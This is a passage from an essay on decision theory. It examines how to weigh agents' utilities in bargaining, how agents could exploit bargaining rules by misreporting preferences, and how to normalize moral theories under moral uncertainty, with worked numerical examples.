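In the second case, Bob's utility equals the number of units he has, up to one unit. It then rises a ninth as fast until he has 1.9 units, and stays constant after that. Controlling all the resources would raise his utility from 1 to 1.1, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten. Between 1 and 1.9 units, each additional unit adds 10/9 to the sum if Bob has it and 1 if Alice has it. Alice therefore gives Bob nine tenths of what she owns, although this raises his original utility by only 0.1.

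I think this is the more damaging example, because Bob has no more power than Alice.

The rule measures an agent's power by how little that agent could gain from controlling the other. It treats the Republic and Bob alike, even though the Republic could gain little because it already has a galaxy, and Bob because he is easily satisfied.

Armstrong accepted both calculations. He replied that when utilities are linear, the possible outcomes form a straight line, and any rule that maximizes a sum will almost always pick an endpoint. He expected such cases to be rare because real agents value different resources at different rates. His critic in the treasure case disagreed, arguing that preferences are roughly linear when stakes are small and that people tend to value interchangeable goods similarly.

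Wei Dai suggested a rule like Nash's, which often picks the middle of the line. Armstrong answered that the middle is no better in expectation, because a utility function already includes any aversion to risk. Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) develops a similar argument. When an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both prescribe a coin toss, but an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility cannot strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Peitler also requires that any mixture of two chosen outcomes be acceptable, as well as Pareto optimality, independence of scale, and weak forms of symmetry and of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only the relative utilitarian solution meets all these conditions. However, these conditions apply within a single bargaining problem, and the arbitrator's preferences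 may change from one problem to the next, so they don't produce the fixed rate that Armstrong's theorem requires. Peitler also characterizes a version with unequal weights, which could represent bargaining power directly instead of inferring it from what each side wants.

Armstrong's cap on losses gives little protection here, because Carol can lose up to 1.1 units and owns only 1.0. His other safeguard is to consider only deals that leave nobody worse off, which reduces expected gains somewhat. This lets the players in Wei Dai's two cases keep what they started with, but it doesn't help Alice in the treasure hunt. Bob could find treasure worth 2 on his own, and Alice could find none. Since Bob has slightly less to gain from control, he gets the whole treasure, even though they need each other to find most of it. Nash's rule would give Alice 4 and Bob 6. Armstrong pointed out that Alice would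 still get any item that made up a sufficiently larger share of the treasure's total value for her than for Bob.

### Lying about preferences

If wanting little from others earns an agent more weight, agents have a reason to pretend they want little, or even to change their preferences. The standard solutions have a similar weakness. In *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, Armstrong (2013) shows that under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and mutual worth rules, a player who knows everyone's preferences can force any admissible pure outcome by lying, as long as the other player is honest. An outcome is admissible under the first two rules if both players prefer it to the disagreement point, and under the mutual worth rule if its scaled sum is higher than that of the disagreement point.

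The liar claims to dislike every admissible outcome except the desired one so much that the others stop being admissible. In the cake example, Nash's rule selects (4, 9) when both players are honest. Player 1 would rather have (5, 7), and can get it by claiming that (4, 9) and (2, 10) are both slightly worse than no deal. Under the other two rules, the lie must also leave the scale unchanged, which the liar can ensure by claiming to love some outcome that the other player hates. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the liar must also make the desired outcome look like an equal split. Armstrong thinks the result is worst for this rule, since the players give up some expected gains for fairness and a liar can still choose the outcome.

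If both players lie in this way, they usually end up at the disagreement point. Suppose player 2 tells the corresponding lie in favor of (2, 10), and both exaggerate enough to rule out lotteries. Then no deal appears acceptable to both, and they get (−1, 4), which is worse for each player than any of the three outcomes they were bargaining over.

Armstrong left open whether repeated lying and counter-lying would settle into an equilibrium. Economists had partly answered this for agents who divide a stock of goods. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), Sobel studies two agents who may misreport their utilities under a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. One equilibrium result is the division they would reach by trading in a competitive market with equal incomes, subject to certain constraints. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative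 Utilitarianism* (2001) extends this to the relative utilitarian solution and any number of agents, and gives conditions under which no other pure-strategy equilibrium outcome exists. In these models, agents can still reach a deal when they all lie. But unlike Armstrong's agents, they may report only utility functions that increase with the amount of each good, so they cannot claim that receiving more would make them worse off.

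In *Lying in negotiations* (2014), Armstrong extended his result to every bargaining rule that depends only on the players' utilities and the disagreement point. If some possible partner's preferences would lead to a given outcome, a liar can claim to have those preferences. Such lying does no harm under a random dictatorship, where chance picks one player to decide everything, because a player gains nothing by misleading the others. Such rules seemed to Armstrong the only safe ones, but they give up most of the gains from trade. His other remedies are to discover the partner's real preferences, for instance from their history or code, to hide one's own preferences, or to deal with many partners at once, since it is hard to find one lie that exploits them all.

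Peitler offers a procedure that discourages exaggeration. Each agent proposes an outcome and states how good it is for every agent, on a scale from 0 for disagreement to 1 for that agent's best result. If the proposals differ, the agents take turns responding to the one with the highest total stated utility. Each can accept the outcome or take the utility that the proposal claimed for them, and if anyone takes the claimed utility, everyone else gets only the disagreement point. A proposer who inflates the numbers therefore gives someone a reason to reject the proposal. In equilibrium, all the agents propose the same relative utilitarian outcome and carry it out immediately. The agents need to know each other's preferences to make accurate proposals, while in Armstrong's setting that knowledge makes lying effective.

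### Must everyone gain from the deal?

Treutlein objects to choosing weights by rescaling utility functions at all. He argues that a compromise must give every participant a positive expected gain by their own beliefs, because rational players would otherwise decline to join. His Example 7 shows how rescaling can violate this requirement. Player 1 can help player 2 at some cost, and player 2 can choose an action that is better for both. The four possible outcomes are (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). If each player does what is best for themselves, they get (0, 0).

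Treutlein scales the utilities by their variance. Both players' utilities have the same variance across the four outcomes, so the rule selects the outcome with the largest unscaled sum. The sums are 0, −4, 2 and −2, so it selects (−1, 3), which leaves player 1 worse off than with no deal. Equalizing the distance from each player's worst outcome to their best, or from their average to their best, gives the same result because those distances are also the same for both players.

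In the example, player 1 already gets the best possible result without a deal, which conflicts with the assumption in Treutlein's own model that everyone can gain. Adding a fifth outcome, (0.1, 0.1), fixes this, and all three methods still choose (−1, 3). The mutual worth solution would choose (0.1, 0.1). Player 1 could gain at most 0.1 from complete control and player 2 could gain 3, so it gives player 1's utility thirty times the weight of player 2's. Measuring from the disagreement point therefore protects player 1 here, but Wei Dai's cases show that it doesn't always protect players, which is partly why Treutlein rejects Armstrong's rule.

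A defender of rescaling can reply that the players should judge the rule before they know which position they will occupy. Someone with an even chance of being either player in Example 7 expects (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 from the compromise, and should accept the risk of losing. Treutlein anticipates this reply, arguing that even agents who follow updateless decision theory, or who know very little about their situation, have some prior beliefs, and the deal must be worthwhile given those beliefs. In this example, anyone who thinks they are more than 75% likely to be player 1 should refuse. One of Armstrong's commenters similarly noted that most agents have a rough idea of how they compare with their likely partners. The expected-value calculation also weighs player 1's loss against player 2's gain, so it already assumes an exchange rate between their utilities.

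## Comparing moral theories held by one agent

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces the same problem as two bargaining agents. One way to decide is to multiply each theory's value for an option by one's credence in the theory, add up the results and choose the option with the largest total. Philosophers call this maximizing expected choiceworthiness. But a theory's values, like an agent's utilities, have no natural scale, so the totals depend on arbitrary choices of scale.

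*Intertheoretic utility comparison* (Armstrong, 2018) gives an example from population ethics, slightly altered here. An agent has 99% credence in average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average utility, and 1% in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total utility. In an otherwise empty universe, the agent can create one person with utility 10 or a thousand people with utility 1 each. The first option has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10, and the second has 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The agent therefore creates the thousand people, even though this is the better option only under total utilitarianism, in which it has 1% credence.

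Armstrong also considers a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Creating ten thousand people with utility 0.000001 each then has an expected value of about 2 × 10²⁹⁰⁴, which outweighs all other considerations.

Adding the raw numbers assumes that average and total utilitarianism assign the same value to worlds with one person. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that we could just as well equate their values in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people. Average utilitarianism would then determine the choice in almost every real case, even for someone who thought the theory very unlikely to be true. If we instead scale each theory so that its best and worst options differ by 1, the single person scores 0.99 and the thousand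 people score 0.01.

A normalization is a method for choosing such scales. If it divides theory 1's values by s₁ and theory 2's by s₂, and the agent's credences in them are p₁ and p₂, the agent maximizes U1 + μU2 with μ = p₂s₁/(p₁s₂). This μ is Armstrong's exchange rate with credences included.

### Five ways to set the scale

Armstrong's post presents five normalizations from joint work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. If a policy, meaning a complete plan of action, is picked at random from those available, its expected utility under a given theory is a random quantity. Each normalization sets one statistic of that quantity to 1. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets most of these statistics as the largest amount of utility an agent would give up to change how the decision is made.

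| Normalization | Statistic set to 1 | What the agent would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Best minus worst | Taking control from an opponent who seeks the worst |
| Mean-max | Best minus mean | Taking control from a random process |
| Min-mean | Mean minus worst | Replacing that opponent with a random process |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two random policies | Getting the better of two random outcomes instead of the worse |
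| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | No such interpretation |

The mutual worth solution also fits this interpretation, but Nash's solution does not. For mutual worth, the relevant quantity is how much utility a theory would give up to move from the default to full control. Each theory's sacrifice is measured in its own utility, so the interpretation explains what a method measures but doesn't provide a common unit for comparing theories.

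All five are individual normalizations, which scale each theory using only the values it assigns to the options. A collective normalization may also use the other theories and the credences, as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do.

The choice of method can matter even in a small case. Suppose options A, B, C and D have values of 1, 0, 0 and 0 under theory 1, and 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 under theory 2. The agent has 54% credence in theory 1 and 46% in theory 2. Under mean-max, theory 1's best option is 0.75 above its mean of 0.25, so A scores 0.54/0.75 = 0.72. Theory 2's best option is 0.5 above its mean of 0.5, so B scores 0.46/0.5 = 0.92. C and D score half as much as B under every method.

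| Normalization | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Choice if D is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.54 | 0.46 | A | A |
| Mean-max | 0.72 | 0.92 | B | B |
| Min-mean | 2.16 | 0.92 | A | A |
| Mean difference | 1.44 | 1.23 | A | A |
| Variance | 1.25 | 1.30 | B | A |

### Three tests

Armstrong compares the methods by asking which changes should make no difference. One test is negation, which requires a theory and its opposite to get the same scale. Mean-max fails this test. Theory 1's best option is 0.75 above its mean, but if we reverse the sign of all its values, the best option is only 0.25 above the mean, so the reversed theory gets three times the weight. Min-mean fails for the same reason, and the other three methods pass.

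Another test is whether a method's choice changes when we add or delete a clone, an option that each theory values exactly as much as another option. D is a clone of C, and deleting it changes the variance method's choice from B to A. Deleting D doesn't change mean-max's choice, but adding a clone of A to the original four options does. The clone makes a random choice better by theory 1's standards, and mean-max switches to A, by 0.90 to 0.77. Only min-max always passes, because adding or deleting a clone can't change any theory's best or worst value.

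The last test is whether irrelevant information changes the scale. Suppose the agent will learn which of two equally likely situations has arisen, and only the choice in the second matters under theory 2. If the second situation is then split into two equally likely versions that differ only in ink color, a policy can specify a different choice for each, so a random policy averages two independent choices. This halves the variance for theory 2 and raises its weight by about 41%, though nothing of moral importance has changed. Mean difference has a similar problem. The other three methods pass, because the maximum, minimum and mean of a weighted sum of independent choices are the weighted sums of their maxima, minima and means. Armstrong considered the failure a big worry because it prevents an agent from ignoring irrelevant facts, such as the exact color of a distant star.

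Min-max thus passes all three tests, which surprised Armstrong, who called it the "dumbest" of the methods. He still preferred mean-max because he thought an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best, and it wasn't clear to him why the worst possible outcome should matter. He also thought that taking the worst outcome into account could invite extortion. He wrote that the project had failed in a certain sense, because no method was clearly better than the others in every way.

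A commenter suggested making one dollar equally valuable under every theory, so that the scale wouldn't depend on remote possibilities. Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar reflects only local conditions. The commenter also noticed that if a theory has diminishing returns to money, spending less on it makes a dollar more valuable by its standards. The rule then lowers the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less on it, until the theory gets nothing.

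### When the methods agree

In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, Armstrong (2017) argues for individual normalization in the special case where two theories, after rescaling, assign the same set of values to the options but in a different order. His example uses the values −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The agent can then treat both theories as one utility function and be uncertain only about which option leads to which value. This is ordinary uncertainty about consequences, so the agent should maximize expected value using its credences in the theories. All five methods give this result because the two theories have identical statistics.

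Cotton-Barratt suspected that the argument assumed too little to support its conclusion, and that matching the options differently might change the result. Armstrong replied that it would not. The argument covers the choice between one person and a thousand, where both theories' values can be rescaled to 0 and 1, but not the four-option example, since no rescaling makes 1, 0, 0, 0 match 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5.

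It also assumes that only the values matter, not which options have them. An earlier post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, states this as a symmetry axiom. A commenter on that post rejected the axiom because some outcomes are much easier to achieve than others. If a comparison ignores this, one could increase a theory's influence by adding impossible outcomes that a rival theory rates as extremely good or bad.

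### A random dictator as the baseline

Mean-max requires a random policy, which is hard to define. If an agent acts by typing, random keystrokes will choose an option with a short name more often than one with a long name, and may choose options that no theory recommends. Armstrong later proposed a different baseline, in which the agent picks a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows that theory's best policy. The random-dictator normalization divides each theory's values by the difference in value between its best policy and this lottery. This removes the effect of clones, and irrelevant information still makes no difference.

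The random-dictator lottery only sets the scale, so the agent can still choose a compromise. Suppose n equally likely theories each assign 1 to a different favorite option, x to a shared second choice and 0 to everything else. The lottery never picks the second choice, but the normalized sum is highest for that option whenever x is greater than 1/n.

The method's main defect, which Armstrong recognized, is that it counts credence twice. Suppose two theories have credences of 90% and 10%, and each values its own favorite at 1 and the other's at 0. The lottery is worth 0.9 by the first theory's standards, only 0.1 below the best, so that theory's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The second theory's gap is 0.9, so its weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into weights of 81 to 1. The same happens with ten equally likely theories if nine of them agree. Armstrong considered using the square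 roots of the credences, but this and other obvious remedies made the results jump when a credence approached zero or two theories became nearly identical.

### Equal say and the case for variance

MacAskill and colleagues, Armstrong's former collaborators, reached a different conclusion from his. They judge normalizations by a principle of equal say, which requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. They reject mean-max and min-mean because these methods treat a theory and its opposite differently.

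Their case against min-max concerns Sophie, who can save her family from a murderer at her door by lying. She has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism that caps value at ten billion happy lives and limits disvalue to ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The absolutist theory classes nearly all options as either permissible or forbidden, so the difference between lying and telling the truth spans its whole range. The lives of a few relatives make up only a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range. Under min-max Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

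Min-max uses only the best and worst options, which is why it passes Armstrong's clone test but fails in Sophie's case. Any method that takes into account how often the stakes are high has to count or weigh options, so its results depend on how we divide them up.

MacAskill and colleagues offer two arguments for variance, the first of which is geometric. A theory's values for n options define a point in n-dimensional space, and the theories that are indifferent between all options form a line. Theories on that line have no influence on any decision, so another theory's distance from the line can measure its influence. If all theories are the same Euclidean distance from the line, they have equal variance. But if distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports min-max, and if it means the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports a third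 method, based on the average distance from the median. They accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right measure.

The second argument adapts the idea of voting power and assumes we don't know what the other theories recommend. Suppose we add a small credence p in a theory that values X above Y by g. This reverses the overall ranking of X and Y only if Y was ahead by less than about pg, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to g. When the ranking changes, the theory also gains g, so its expected gain is proportional to g². Averaged over all pairs of options, this is proportional to the variance. If we count only the chance of changing the ranking, the result is proportional to g, and the argument supports mean difference instead.

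I find the voting argument more convincing because it measures influence by what a theory can achieve. Its weak point is the assumption of ignorance, since many moral theories agree on most questions. A theory that usually agrees with the majority needs less weight of its own.

Variance normalization may also discourage exaggeration when the theories belong to different people. Under min-max, someone can gain influence by rating every acceptable option at 1 and everything else at 0. This raises the variance, so variance normalization shrinks that person's scale. In the 2018 post, Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization discourages lying in certain circumstances if the liar doesn't know the others' utilities. This protection depends on people agreeing about how likely the outcomes are, which voters rarely do. Honest reporting also doesn't guarantee a good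 result, while min-max with strategic voters becomes approval voting, a fairly good system in which people mark the options they accept.

### Which options, and when?

A normalization also needs a set of options to measure. Narrow methods use only the options in the current decision. When there are two, every narrow method picks the one preferred by the theories with more total credence, which can produce a cycle. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C > B > A, 30% in one that ranks A > C > B, and 30% in one that ranks B > A > C. The agent then chooses B over A and C over B, each with 70% of its credence in favor, but A over C with 60%.

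Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory one has any credence in. This can happen when the scale changes between choices. Suppose three equally likely theories evaluate three proposals, and each proposal is worth 1 according to two theories and −10 according to the third, which is a different theory each time. A narrow method accepts every proposal by a two-thirds majority, and every theory values the result at 1 + 1 − 10 = −8.

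MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer a broad method, which sets one scale for all the decisions the agent might face. They weight those decisions by the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities the agent would assign before learning anything. The scale then stays fixed, as Armstrong's 2010 theorem requires. The broad method also weakens the clone objection. If C and D share the probability that C would have alone, the variance method selects A with or without D. Few people know their fundamental prior, but MacAskill and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a procedure for making it.

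Setting a scale in advance can have consequences that seem unacceptable later. Wei Dai raised the case of an agent who normalizes while uncertain about the size of the universe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe is large and total utilitarianism has a million units of value at stake, and a 99% chance that the universe is small and it has one unit at stake. A rival theory has one unit at stake either way. Total utilitarianism's expected stake is about 10,000, so the method divides its values by 10,000. On the common scale, it then has 100 times as much at stake as its rival if the universe is large, but only a ten-thousandth as much if the universe is small. If the agent has equal credence in the two theories, learning the size of the universe therefore gives total utilitarianism either nearly all the influence or nearly none.

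Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size of the universe, but he wasn't satisfied with the result. Separate scales prevent the swing, but they also lose the efficiency of a rate fixed before the agent learns the size. By the standards of both theories, total utilitarianism should have more influence where it has more at stake, in exchange for less elsewhere. The swing is therefore a consequence of efficiency, though an agent who has just learned the size may still object to it.

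In another exchange, Wei Dai asked whether the best policy means the best the agent could realistically do or the best possible with unlimited power. Moving from one person's share of the universe to all of it might multiply the stakes by eight billion for a theory that values resources linearly, but only by 2 or 100 for a theory with steeply diminishing returns. Armstrong chose the realistic version. Two people with the same moral views but different abilities would then weigh those views differently, which Wei Dai found strange. The issue also affects Armstrong's 2019 research agenda for combining a person's preferences into one utility function, because conflicting preferences need a common scale before they can be added. The agenda refers to the 2018 post.

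### Letting the theories bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, avoid choosing a scale by applying Nash's rule to the theories, with each theory's gain raised to the power of the agent's credence in it. Rescaling a theory's utilities doesn't change the result, so a theory with a tiny credence cannot gain influence simply because its utilities are large numbers. If the disagreement point is the worst value for each theory, the agent in the choice between creating one person and a thousand would draw lots, with a 99% chance of creating the one person.

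Theories don't negotiate, so nothing determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available value for each theory, a random dictator, and doing nothing as possible disagreement points. With some disagreement points, bargaining can still select the option favored by a theory with very low credence.

A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on how the agent groups decisions. Suppose Jenny faces two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The values below are listed with utilitarianism first and common-sense morality second.

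| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, for an expected result of (0, 0). If she treats them as one decision, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, for (9, 9). Separate bargaining is worse by both theories, just as it was for the players with the aircraft carrier. But nobody can treat a whole lifetime of choices as one decision. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, they found it neither clearly superior nor clearly inferior.

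In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose a more definite disagreement point. They give each theory a share of the agent's resources in proportion to its credence, and assume that without a deal each share goes where its theory recommends. A donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors deworming and 40% in one that favors soup kitchens therefore splits the money 60 to 40. If each extra dollar does equal good, maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' values would generally give everything to one charity, however the values were normalized.

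The agent can also treat the theories as parties to a bargain. Suppose a donor is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which recommends funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which recommends funding contraception. Spending half on each accomplishes nothing by either theory. If each theory assigns a value of 3 to malaria prevention and 10 to the cause it recommends, the Nash solution is to spend everything on malaria prevention, for a gain of 3 each. This proposal explains why many philanthropists divide their money between causes, but it must still address Jenny's problem.

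All these approaches give each theory one credence for the whole decision. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credence vary from action to action. For example, a firefighting robot can save either a patient or a supply of insulin. It lacks the computing power to predict the effects of saving the insulin, so they reduce the robot's credence in utilitarianism for that action only. They prove that a broad class of methods can then choose an action that every theory rates as worse than an alternative. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

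For example, let theory 1 value X at 10 and Y at 9, and let theory 2 value them at 2 and 1. If the credences in theories 1 and 2 are 10% and 90% for X but 50% each for Y, then X scores 2.8 and Y scores 5. Subtracting 8 from both of theory 1's values changes none of its preferences, but X now scores 2 and Y scores 1. When credences vary by action, the theories therefore need a common zero point as well as a common unit.
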